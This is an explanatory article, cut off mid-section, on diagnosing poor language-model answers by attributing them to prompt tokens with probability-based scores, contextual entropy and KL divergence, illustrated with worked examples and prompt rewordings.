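# Tracing a language model's poor answer to tokens in the prompt, and testing the diagnosis by rewording

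## Tokens, probabilities and the question of what caused a bad answer

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, starting from a prompt supplied by the user, which may be a question, an instruction or a passage to work on. Some answers are poor, such as a wrong date, a muddled paragraph, or a table where the user asked for a list. Token-level diagnosis uses the probabilities that the model computes as it processes the prompt and generates the answer to try to find which words of the prompt led to a poor answer. Anyone can test such a diagnosis by changing the prompt. If one word was responsible, replacing it with a better one should improve the answer.

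Since the mid-2010s, researchers have scored the words of an input by their influence on a neural network's output. Applying this to models that write free text is newer, as is using only the model's own probabilities. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do both for eight small models at Argonne National Laboratory. In one case, they also reword the prompt based on the diagnosis and get a better answer.

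### Tokens, logits and decoding

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, most tokens are close to whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A search for the token that caused a bad answer may therefore lead to only part of a word.

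At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The model computes them from logits, which are raw numbers that can be negative and need not add up to any particular total. A function called softmax converts logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. Jurafsky and Martin give an example for the words "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it measures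 how far one token leads another.

A decoding method then picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" a third of the time. Lowering the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.

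Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners seldom use greedy decoding with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. It is useful for diagnosis, though, because the same prompt should always give the same response. Under sampling, a different answer to a reworded prompt may be due to chance rather than the rewording. Shilpika and colleagues warn, however, that log-probabilities can shift slightly between runs on graphics processors even when the text is identical, because the hardware adds numbers in varying order and the rounding differs. They enforced deterministic settings for their measurements, which slowed the computation somewhat.

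### The probability of a whole response

Once the model has picked a token, it adds that token to the text and computes a fresh distribution. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, with one factor for each token. For a response of three tokens r₁, r₂, r₃ to a prompt p:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃ | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × P(r₃ | p, r₁, r₂)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose somebody asks for the height of a mountain and the model answers "1,611" in three tokens, "1", "," and "611". If their probabilities are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.75, the response has a probability of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.64. The answer "1,622" shares the first two tokens. If "622" has a probability of 0.24 as the third token, the probability of that answer is about 0.21.

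Products of this kind shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore usually add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The natural logarithms of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.75 are −0.11, −0.05 and −0.29, so "1,611" has a log-probability of about −0.44, while "1,622" has one of about −1.58. Comparing the two sums token by token shows that the difference of 1.14 comes entirely from the third token.

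The same arithmetic works for a response that already exists. One can feed the model a prompt together with the response and read off the probability of each response token, without letting the model choose any tokens. A response used this way is a fixed response. If one changes a word of the prompt and feeds in the same response again, the change in its log-probability measures how much the response depended on that word. Shilpika and colleagues obtain all their scores this way. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can get these probabilities, and some commercial services supply part of them. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *using logprobs*, describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token.

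### How a few words can tip an answer

The example above is based on a real mountain, Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland, Australia. A 2016 survey measured its height as 1,611 metres, but older sources give 1,622, and some government websites still repeat the old figure. Around the start of 2025, a blogger typed "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" into OpenAI's playground, a web page that displayed next-token probabilities. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, wrote "1" and ",", then gave "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" a probability of 23.68% for the next token. The example rounds these two figures, but its 0.90 and 0.95 are invented. The model had learned both heights from its training text.

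GPT-4o, a later model, seemed much less likely to make this mistake. It gave "611" a probability of 99.3% and "622" 0.7%, and the old figure appeared in six of 500 sampled answers. The blogger then added the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" before the same prompt. The probability of "622" rose to 67.9% and that of "611" fell to 32.1%, so greedy decoding would now always give the wrong height instead of the right one. The gap between the two logits had shifted by 5.7 towards "622".

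These models are old, and the same words do not cause errors in others. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same period, was not affected by the bank balance, but it produced 1,622 when the blogger asked for a table of Australian states with their highest elevations. The example is useful because the rival answer was visible in the probabilities before anything went wrong, though the words that caused the error are easier to spot than usual.

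Researchers call this dependence on wording prompt sensitivity, and later models still show it. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-3 reacted strongly to the phrasing and order of the examples in its prompt, while later systems react to things like the requested output format or the available tools. The studies reviewed in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) show that irrelevant context, the position of information and formatting also make a difference. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) warns that a minor rephrasing can change the number a model gives. Sampling noise does not explain all of this. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked the same set of genes under two similar prompts, and for some models the two top-20 lists hardly overlapped, although each prompt gave very stable lists when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis,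 so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in the request.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) define prompt sensitivity as the difference in the next token's log-probability between two prompts with the same meaning. They show that, to a first approximation, this difference is at most the product of two quantities: how steeply the log-probability responds to changes in the model's internal representation of the prompt, and how far apart the two prompts' representations are. An image classifier tends to bring the representations of same-class pictures closer together as it processes them, but in the small open language models that Liu and Chu tested, the representations of prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. A high upper bound does not prove that the difference is large, but sensitivity fell when they forced the distance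 to zero at a chosen layer.

### What counts as a poor answer

People use the word "hallucination" for several different faults. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers have applied it to text unfaithful to a source document, claims that contradict the facts, and output that conflicts with an instruction, its context or logic. One prompt can produce more than one fault. When Shilpika and colleagues asked five models what year Albert Einstein visited Mars, only the Llama model avoided an incorrect response, and gpt-neo returned a string of blank spaces under greedy decoding.

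What to measure depends on the kind of fault. A false answer is often wrong because of a single token, such as "622", so the natural measure is the difference in log-probability between that token and the correct one. An incoherent paragraph has no single deciding token, so one has to measure the log-probability of the whole response, where many harmless tokens may obscure the few that matter. When the model ignores an instruction, the problem is a missing influence. If the user asked for three sentences and got ten, one would measure whether the response depends on the word "three" at all, and a score near zero would indicate that the word had little influence.

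### Causes that lie outside the prompt

Some wrong answers have little to do with wording. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have the facts but make a mistake in the working, such as dropping a digit in a long multiplication. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate cases where a model does not hold the correct answer from those where it does but still answers wrongly. They found that the second kind of error is common and occurs on different questions in different models, so a diagnosis made on one model may not apply to another.

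Kim and colleagues tested this distinction on factual questions that two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly. They asked the questions again with different wording, instructions and decoding settings, without adding hints. For about 62% of the errors, the model answered correctly under at least one of these conditions. For about 36% it never did, and for the remaining 2% it expressed uncertainty. The 62% overstates how often rewording alone corrects an error, because it includes corrections that came from a changed instruction or decoding setting, and because a single correct answer is enough, so lucky guesses count. The 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that such changes cannot correct, since another paraphrase might have worked.

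Larger models seem to have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The test of recall was strict, because a model had to answer four questions about each fact correctly in most attempts, and two of those questions gave the answer and asked for the subject.

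Rewording a prompt might bring out a fact the model has stored, but no single style of phrasing seems to help across the board. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded closely after the source with more natural ones and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. This result does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because the average can stay the same while answers to individual questions flip in opposite directions.

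### The diagnostic loop

The procedure for finding a cause in the prompt has four steps:

1. Fix the bad response, preferably one from greedy decoding, so that there is a definite text to explain.
2. Give each prompt token an importance score, a number for how much it contributed to that response. Most methods get it through a perturbation, a deliberate change to the prompt such as deleting, masking or replacing a token.
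3. Form a hypothesis about one token: that the model would have expected a different word there, for example, or that a stray number is pulling the answer towards itself.
4. Reword the prompt at that point, change nothing else, and let the model answer again.

The bank-balance case shows why the third step needs care. Removing the sentence restores the right height, so the sentence was responsible. But we can't tell from that comparison whether the cause was the number 1,622, any four-digit number, or simply an odd remark before the question. Testing a sentence about $1,750 would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

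Methods differ most in the second step. One approach, used in the Argonne group's attribution score, compares each prompt token with the tokens the model would have expected in its place. Another tries to explain why the model chose the wrong output token over a contrast token, the correct one it could have written there. Others look for groups of tokens that act together, because scoring each token alone can miss them.

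These methods return scores for any response, including correct ones and ones that are wrong for lack of knowledge, because every response depends on some part of its prompt. A high score is therefore not proof of a fault, and it may not accurately reflect how much the response depends on that token. Researchers distinguish between plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people would pick out, and faithfulness, which is how well it matches what actually changes the model's behaviour. To check faithfulness, Shilpika and colleagues remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure the log-probability of the fixed response again, which should drop sharply. If they keep only those tokens, it should hardly drop. These checks also perturb the prompt, and their results depend on what replaces the removed tokens.

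## Comparing each prompt token with the replacements the model expected

If a user asks a model to put some results in a list and the model answers with a table, the attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues measures how much that response depended on the word "list". The score compares the probability of the response given the prompt as written with its probability when the identity of one token, here "list", is left open. The response depends on "list" if it is much more probable with that word than with the average plausible word in its place, and fits other words better if it is less probable.

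A model cannot process a prompt with a gap in it, so one has to calculate the second probability from other probabilities that the model outputs.

### A model as a distribution over texts

Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of a prompt, or any other text of finite length, just as it does for a response. Shilpika and colleagues therefore treat a language model as a stochastic process, which is a series of random quantities (here one token per position) together with the probabilities of all the sequences they can form. One can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a word in the middle of a text is given the words after it, even though the model only predicts forwards.

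Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues describe the outlook behind this approach in their training slides, *Explainable AI for Science*. Training gives a model an approximation of the statistical distribution its data came from, along with a rule for choosing outputs. The researchers study what a model does with these rather than how it computes them, so the score doesn't use the model's internal representations.

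A language model does not always define a probability distribution over finite texts. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) describe pathological cases where some of the probability "leaks" onto sequences that never end, so the probabilities of all finite texts add up to less than 1. They prove that this does not happen in many popular families of models. The attribution score would still be valid if it did, because the score depends only on the probability that a text begins with certain tokens, whether or not the text ever ends.

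With some models, one can't tell which words the model expected at the start of the prompt. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) points out that several models, such as the Yi series, have no special token to mark the beginning of a text and so give no probability for the first token. Later positions are unaffected, since their probabilities depend on the tokens before them.

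It is less clear how good a chat model's probabilities for prompt text are. Developers often train these models to write responses but not to predict what users type. The models' predictions of prompt text then come mostly from earlier training on general text. The formulas still apply, but "the token the model would have expected" may reflect how web pages are written more than how people write prompts.

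### Deriving the score

Call the token in question x, the prompt text before it b, the prompt text after it a, and the response r. The attribution score A is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

A = ln [ P(r | b, x, a) / P(r | b, a) ]

The numerator is the probability of the fixed response given the full prompt, which we can read off directly. In the denominator, b and a stay in place with an unknown token between them.

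To get the denominator, one marginalises: one takes every token t that could stand in that position, finds the probability of the response with t in place, and averages the results, weighting each token by how probable it is there. Writing w(t) for the weight:

P(r | b, a) = sum over all t of w(t) × P(r | b, t, a)

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, had already used this kind of average to explain classifiers, such as models that label film reviews as positive or negative. In one example, the sentence was "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with "not" lowered the probability of the label "positive" from 0.979 to 0.457, while replacing it with "a" lowered it only to 0.977. Neither word is likely in that position, so "not" had a weight of only 0.002 and "a" had a weight of 0.009. The large drop caused by "not"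 therefore hardly affected the average.

The weights came from BERT, a separate model trained partly to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. A generative model's next-token distribution at the open position depends only on the text before that position. After "Put the results in a", for instance, the model may give "chart" a high probability even if the words that follow make no sense for a chart.

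Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of further evidence, corrects for this:

w(t) = P(t | b) × P(a | b, t) / sum over all u of [ P(u | b) × P(a | b, u) ]

P(t | b) is the prior, the probability of t given only the text before it. P(a | b, t) is the probability of the rest of the prompt once t is in place. A replacement gets a large weight if it follows naturally from the earlier text and leads naturally to the later text. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the weights add up to 1.

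Every quantity on the right-hand side is a forward prediction. We substitute t into the prompt, run the model on the prompt and response together, and read off the probability of each token after t. The product of these probabilities over the remaining prompt tokens is P(a | b, t), and the product over the response tokens is P(r | b, t, a).

A long stretch of later prompt text can dominate the weights, because small differences in token probability multiply. If a replacement makes each of the next 300 tokens 1% less probable, the probability of that text falls to about a twentieth of what it was.

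The calculation includes only single tokens as replacements. If a user writes "list", it covers "table" if that is one token in the model's vocabulary, but not "short summary", which takes at least two. It also doesn't cover deleting or moving the word. The score therefore compares the user's prompt only with prompts of the same length in tokens, which are a small part of the possible rewordings.

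### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Put the results in a list with one line per country", and the model's sampled answer begins with the vertical bar that opens a table. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat this one token as the response and assume that only three words could stand in the place of "list". All the probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate | Prior | Probability of the later prompt text | Product | Weight | Probability of the response |
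|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| list (the word used) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.303 | 0.05 |
| table | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.0040 | 0.606 | 0.40 |
| chart | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.091 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.0066, and dividing each product by this total gives the weights. "Chart" had a higher prior than "list" but ends up with less than a third of its weight, because "with one line per country" seldom follows "chart". The average probability of the response is:

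0.303 × 0.05 + 0.606 × 0.40 + 0.091 × 0.10 = 0.267

The response had a probability of 0.05 with "list", the word actually used. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.267 = 0.1875, so the score for "list" is ln(0.1875) = −1.67. A table was about one-fifth as probable after "list" as it was on average across the plausible words.

"Table" contributes 0.242 of the 0.267, or about 91% of the average. The formula averages probabilities rather than their logarithms, so replacements that make the response very probable affect the average far more than those that make it very improbable. The effect is stronger when the response is a whole paragraph, because its probability can differ by a factor of thousands between replacements, and a few of them may then determine the score.

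Shilpika and colleagues also give a combined formula for the score, which seems to contain the prior twice in its denominator. This is presumably a misprint, since their derivation leads to the version used here. With the extra factor, "list" would score −0.93 instead of −1.67. A word that made no difference to the response should score zero, but with these priors it would score 0.94.

### Positive, negative and near-zero scores

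A positive score means that the response is more probable with the actual token than with the average replacement. If the user had written "table" in the example and received the same response, the score would have been ln(0.40 / 0.267) = 0.41. When a response is bad, tokens with high positive scores are plausible causes, because replacing one with another token that is likely under the model should usually make that response less probable.

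A score near zero means the response is about as probable with the token used as with the average replacement. Either the replacements barely change the response's probability, or the ones that would change it more have too little weight in the average, or their effects cancel out.

A negative score means that the replacements, on average, make the response more probable. At least one of them must then do so individually, as "table" does here. Kim and colleagues found a similar case in a review that their classifier correctly labelled negative. The review used "bit" to soften "disappointing". More forceful words, such as "very", could have replaced "bit", so "bit" counted against the negative label.

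A negative score means that the response makes the token the user chose less probable than it was before. Shilpika and colleagues describe this as a sign that the model prefers other tokens, given the response, but they note that the chosen token may still be one of the model's leading candidates. It could even remain the most probable one.

A negative score on a bad response shows a mismatch between the response and the prompt, but it's easy to misread as evidence that the mismatched word caused the response. In the example, the table appeared despite the word "list", and replacing "list" with "table" would make the unwanted response eight times as probable. Knowing about the mismatch may be useful when a model has ignored an instruction, but changing the mismatched word won't necessarily help. The change might also lead the model to write a different response altogether, which can't be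 predicted from calculations on the old one.

### Contextual entropy

The score is a single number for the token actually used. It doesn't show whether the rest of the prompt allowed only one word in that position or hundreds. Shilpika and colleagues measure this with contextual entropy, which they calculate from the weights:

S = −(sum over all t of w(t) × ln w(t))

The entropy is zero if one token has all the weight. It is largest when all tokens have the same weight, where it equals the logarithm of the number of tokens, or about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

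For "list", "table" and "chart", with weights of 0.303, 0.606 and 0.091, the entropy is:

0.303 × 1.194 + 0.606 × 0.501 + 0.091 × 2.398 = 0.88

Three equally likely words would have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. An entropy of 0.88 corresponds to about 2.4 equally likely words, since e^0.88 is about 2.4.

This is the entropy given only the prompt. A second version also uses the response as evidence about the missing token. Someone who saw the prompt with a gap, followed by a table in reply, would guess that the missing word was "table". Each new weight is the old weight multiplied by the probability of the response with that word in place, then divided by 0.267 so that the weights add up to 1. "List" falls to 0.057, "table" rises to 0.909 and "chart" falls to 0.034. The entropy drops from 0.88 to 0.36, which is equivalent to about 1.4 equally likely words.

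These new weights offer another way to see what the attribution score measures. The weight of "list" fell from 0.303 to 0.057, and the ratio of the unrounded values is 0.1875, exactly the ratio found earlier. Bayes' rule guarantees that the two always agree:

A = ln [ weight of x given prompt and response / weight of x given the prompt alone ]

The token thus changes the probability of the response by the same factor as the response changes the probability of the token. Information theorists call the logarithm of this factor the pointwise mutual information between the token and the response, with the rest of the prompt held fixed.

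### How far the response changes the candidates

Comparing the two entropies shows whether the response narrowed the choice, but not whether it changed which tokens were likely. For example, if two candidates have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the response reverses them, the entropy is 0.33 both times, even though the more likely token has changed.

Shilpika and colleagues therefore also calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each candidate, one takes the logarithm of its old weight divided by its new one, multiplies this by the old weight, and adds up the results. For the table example:

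0.303 × ln(0.303 / 0.057) + 0.606 × ln(0.606 / 0.909) + 0.091 × ln(0.091 / 0.034) = 0.507 − 0.246 + 0.089 = 0.35

The KL divergence is zero when the response leaves the weights unchanged, and positive otherwise. For the reversed pair it is 1.76. It depends on the order of the two distributions, so putting the new weights first in the table example would give 0.24 instead of 0.35. Shilpika and colleagues put the weights given only the prompt first, which makes the measure sensitive to candidates that were plausible until the response nearly ruled them out.

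The divergence covers every candidate, while the attribution score covers only the token used. If a response barely changes the weight of the used token but shifts the rest from one group of alternatives to another, the score will be near zero and the divergence large. Someone looking only at the scores would miss such a token.

### Reading score and entropy together

The table below varies the example to show what different combinations of these measures mean. The candidates are always "list", "table" and "chart", in that order, and the word in the prompt is always "list".

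| Case | Weights | Probability of the response | Score | Entropy, prompt only | Entropy, prompt and response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response conflicts with the token | 0.303, 0.606, 0.091 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.10 | −1.67 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| The response depends on the token | 0.303, 0.606, 0.091 | 0.40, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.43 |
| The context implies the token | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
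| Noise token | 0.303, 0.606, 0.091 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

A response that depends on the token might be the dash that opens a list. This dash is common after "list" and rare after the other two words, so seeing it makes it almost certain that the missing word was "list", and the entropy falls sharply.

The context might imply the token if the prompt went on to say "number each item in the list". The word "list" then has a weight of 0.98 before anyone sees the response. Its score is close to zero even though "table" would still make the response eight times as probable, because "table" has hardly any weight. A near-zero score with low entropy therefore doesn't show that the information in the word is unimportant. It shows that the word adds little to what the rest of the prompt already conveys. (The entropy rises here when one adds the response, from 0.11 to 0.35, because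 a table is surprising after a prompt that so clearly asks for a list. On average over all the responses a model might give, adding the response can't raise the entropy, but for a single response it can.)

Low entropy shows that the context implies the word the user wrote only if that word is among the model's leading candidates. If someone types "lost" instead of "list", the entropy may be low because the model is almost certain that the word should have been "list".

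A noise token has a near-zero score and high entropy. Many words could fit in its place given the rest of the prompt, but which one appears makes no difference to the response. In the example, the response could be the word "Here", if the model is equally likely to start with it whatever format the user requests.

Shilpika and colleagues calculated these measures for seven prompts and eight models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For each prompt and model, they used one greedy response and the most frequent of 500 sampled responses. Tokens with scores between −0.1 and 0.1 mostly had low contextual entropy, and high entropies were concentrated among tokens with clearly positive or negative scores. Adding the response almost always lowered the entropy, and the drop was larger for tokens with higher scores. The KL divergence was mostly negligible for tokens with scores near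 zero.

Part of this pattern follows from the definition of the score. No weight can exceed 1, so the response can raise the weight of "list" from 0.303 to 1 at most, which caps its score at ln(1 / 0.303), or 1.19. The cap is 0.02 for a token with a weight of 0.98 and 4.6 for one with a weight of 0.01. A token can therefore have a clearly positive score only if the rest of the prompt didn't make it almost certain. Two equally indispensable tokens can also have very different scores if one was easier to guess, so ranking by score favours unusual words.

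One prompt labeled a passage "Sentence" and a query "Question". The models generally gave these labels high scores, but gpt-neo, an older model, splits "Sentence" into two tokens, and its scores for the pieces were lower. The split may explain this, because each piece is easy to guess when the other is visible, and an easily guessed token can't score highly.

High entropy, on the other hand, doesn't force a score away from zero, so how often noise tokens occur has to be measured. Shilpika and colleagues found larger entropies for tokens with scores near zero in gpt2 and gpt-neo, the two oldest models, than in the newer ones. They argue that noise tokens should be rare when a well-trained model reads a reasonable prompt, and that a high proportion of them is a sign of poor training convergence, meaning the model has not learned the distribution of its training texts well. They hope to use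 this to spot problems during training.

Their evidence for this is thin. Two weak models out of eight fit the claim, but these models also differ from the others in age, training data and further training as assistants, and they had no separate measure of convergence to compare with the entropies. Even a perfect model should show some noise tokens. If a prompt mentions once that somebody called Maria wants to know the boiling point of water, many other names would fit equally well and none should affect the answer, so the number of noise tokens depends on the prompt as well as the model. A fairer test would run the same prompts on one model at several points in its training and check whether noise tokens become rarer as its predictions improve.

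For diagnosis, entropy mainly helps to interpret near-zero scores. If a word that should have mattered is a noise token, the response did not depend on which of the plausible words the user chose, which suggests the model did not use the word. If the word has low entropy, the rest of the prompt may convey the same information, and testing whether the word mattered would require changing several words at once.

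### The claims that the score is parameter-free and model-agnostic

Shilpika and colleagues call the score parameter-free, meaning that the user has no settings to choose. The sum covers the entire vocabulary, so the user doesn't have to decide how many replacements to try, and the weights come from the model under study, which removes the need for a blank token or a second model to fill the gap. Kim and colleagues instead took their weights from BERT and left out candidates with a probability below 0.00001. ReAgent, a more recent method that also tries plausible replacements, requires the user to set how many tokens to replace and how many attempts to make.

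The user still has to decide which response to explain and how much of it to include, and the scores may differ between the first token of an answer and its first paragraph. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable replacements in future, to reduce the considerable computing time. This would bring back a cut-off like Kim and colleagues', but a low probability cut-off should make little difference unless an excluded token makes the response vastly more probable.

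The score is said to be model-agnostic because it uses only next-token log-probabilities. Methods that rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the model's internal numbers, need access to those numbers, as well as software written for each type of model. Shilpika and colleagues could apply the score to two OLMo models that the software library they used for rival methods did not support.

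Scores from different models aren't directly comparable. Models split words differently, as with "Sentence", and each model weights the replacements by its own expectations. The same word can therefore score differently in two models simply because one assigned it a higher probability. The calculation also needs more than "log-probabilities" suggests. It uses the probability of every vocabulary token at the position being scored, and the probabilities of all the prompt and response tokens that follow each replacement. OpenAI's log-probabilities setting, which covers the tokens that the model writes, does not supply all of these.

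## Three odd results and the rewordings they suggested

Shilpika and colleagues ran the models on their own machines, so they had every probability needed to compute the score. After scoring all the prompts, they picked out three tokens that didn't fit the general pattern and looked at what the model would have predicted in their place. One of these tokens led them to a rewording that improved a poor response.

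### The prompts and the models

Developers trained five of the eight models to follow instructions, while gpt2, gpt-neo and one of the two OLMo models only continue text.

The researchers took seven prompts from popular benchmarks and modified them, for instance by moving the relevant information or making the prompt misleading. Four are short stories that break off mid-sentence, such as one about a surfer who heads to the beach "hoping the weather would". The other three are questions about when the Cassini space probe launched, what "it" refers to in a sentence about a water bottle, and what year Albert Einstein visited Mars. The longest prompt has 44 words.

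Besides greedy decoding, they used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a chosen total, p. The three odd results all come from greedy responses by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and two concern the same response to the Cassini question.

### The question mark after "launched"

The Cassini prompt contains a short passage saying that the probe launched in 1997, and the question "When was the Cassini launched?" Llama's response began with the year, a question mark and a closing quotation mark. It then added "Answer:", repeated the year and started to describe the grammar of "the sentence". The year is right, but the response reads like the rest of a worksheet.

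The question mark at the end of the prompt was worth investigating even though its score was near zero, because its KL divergence was 12.15, unusually high for such a token. The response must therefore have changed the weights of the other candidates. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, a divergence of 12.15 means that the candidates' weights fell by a factor of about 190,000. The only ones that remained plausible were the question mark itself, a colon, a comma, "in" and "on", and "in" had more weight than the question mark.

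Shilpika and colleagues explain this by treating the prompt and response as one text. "When was the Cassini launched in 1997?" reads more smoothly than "When was the Cassini launched? 1997?" They suggest that a slight rephrasing of the question would have suited the model better, but they don't report trying one. Using "in" would hardly have helped get a better response. It fits the response already written, but it leads towards a question that contains its own answer.

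The prompt may have a simpler fault, a missing closing quotation mark. The researchers' list of prompts shows one after the question mark, but they describe the question mark as the final token, and the response contains a quotation mark that closes the question. The model was therefore probably continuing an open quotation.

An unclosed quotation could also explain the large divergence. Many vocabularies have a single token for a question mark followed by a quotation mark. That token would be an obvious way to end a quoted question, but it would fit very badly with a response that continues the quotation. If this is the cause, the natural first edit would be to close the quotation without changing the words.

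The lack of a chat template may also have contributed. A chat template is a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and developers train models like this one to respond to prompts in that form. Shilpika and colleagues mention no template, and their description suggests they used plain text. They assume the response follows the prompt with no gap, and they count the second word of a prompt as position 1, which leaves no room for opening markers. Plain text suits the unfinished stories, but a chat model given a question this way may continue the document instead of answering. The same question in an ordinary chat window might not have produced the worksheet.

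### "Police", "customs" and "security"

Another odd result comes from a story about a police officer who searches a room for clues and notices something strange about a doorknob. The prompt ends with "He made a note to check it more". Llama continued sensibly with "closely" and had the officer walk over to examine the doorknob, so there was no poor response to repair.

The word "police" stood out because its contextual entropy rose, instead of falling, when the researchers took the response into account. The change was tiny, with a KL divergence of 0.0075 in Shilpika and colleagues' training slides, and the score was near zero. The response would have been about as probable with another kind of officer, so "police" is a good example of a noise token.

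More surprisingly, Llama gave the candidates "customs" and "security" substantially more weight than "police". Shilpika and colleagues say that this is closer to US than to UK English, and that such examples can give insight into a model's training text. But "police officer" is standard American English, and "customs officer" isn't especially American.

The weights could also have other causes. Only "The" comes before "police", so the weights depend heavily on the roughly 50 tokens that follow. If each of these were 2% more probable after "customs" than after "police", the weight of "customs" relative to "police" would rise by a factor of 2.7. The next word, "officer", could also make a difference. "The police" is often a complete subject, followed by a verb such as "said" or "are", so "officer" may be less probable there than after "The customs".

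One could test the claim about dialect by giving the model many pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use the British or American term, and checking whether it consistently favours the American one. A single list of candidates can't separate the effect of dialect from that of the surrounding text.

### From "Passage" to "Sentence"

The Cassini prompt labels its text "Passage", which Llama splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the other candidate that the model favoured was "entence", the end of the word "Sentence". Shilpika and colleagues therefore changed the label to "Sentence" and ran the prompt again. They also tried the non-word "Passentence", in which only "age" changes. The slides by Shilpika and colleagues show how the responses begin:

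| Label in the prompt | Response |
|---|---|
| Passage | 1997?" Answer: "1997." The sentence is a simple declarative sentence … |
| Sentence | ". The answer is 1997. The sentence is in the past tense … |
| Passentence | The same as for "Sentence" |

All three responses give the right year, so the edit did not correct a factual error. The new response is more coherent, as Shilpika and colleagues say, because it closes the quotation straight away and states the answer in a full sentence, whereas the original first turned the year into part of a question. But it still discusses grammar, which nobody had asked about. The researchers judged coherence themselves rather than measuring it, though most readers would probably agree in this case.

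Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" alters more than the token with the negative score, since it also removes "Pass" and may change the number of tokens. "Passentence" is a useful test because it keeps "Pass". It still leads to the better response, so the improvement didn't depend on removing "Pass" or on using a real word as the label.

Either "entence" helped or "age" did harm. If "age" did harm, many other endings might have worked just as well. Testing a label such as "Passport" would help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers report no other replacements.

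### Why the score did not predict the improvement

The negative score of "age" means that the poor response had lowered its weight, and the other candidates gained what it lost. If "entence" was the only other strong candidate, it gained most of this weight, so it made the poor response more probable than average. In that case, the calculation favoured "entence" because it fit the response that the researchers wanted to replace.

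Even so, using "entence" led to a different response. This can happen because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, while the score covers the whole response. Suppose the poor response opens with "1997", which has a probability of 0.5 after "Passage" but 0.3 after "Passentence", and the rest of the response is ten times as probable after "Passentence". The edit then makes the whole response six times as probable, since 0.3 / 0.5 × 10 = 6. But if some other token has a probability above 0.3 at the first step, greedy decoding chooses that token and never reaches the part that became more probable.

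These figures are only an illustration, but the real responses differ from the start. The original opens with the year, and the new one with a quotation mark and a full stop. Scoring only the opening would have shown more directly which prompt tokens led the model to begin that way.

The scores and weights can help find replacements that make an unwanted response less probable. These are the candidates that lose weight when the response is taken into account, so the candidate that gains the most weight is the wrong choice for this purpose.

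Repetition may explain why "entence" suited the original response, which contains the word "sentence" twice. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes contextual entrainment, in which a model gives higher probabilities to tokens that have already appeared in its context. The effect occurred even with randomly chosen tokens, although meaning affects its size. The bank balance that drew GPT-4o towards the wrong height for a mountain fits this pattern.

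*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as a difference in log-probabilities. For a token w that appears in a context c placed before a question q, the difference is:

ln P(w | c, q) − ln P(w | q)

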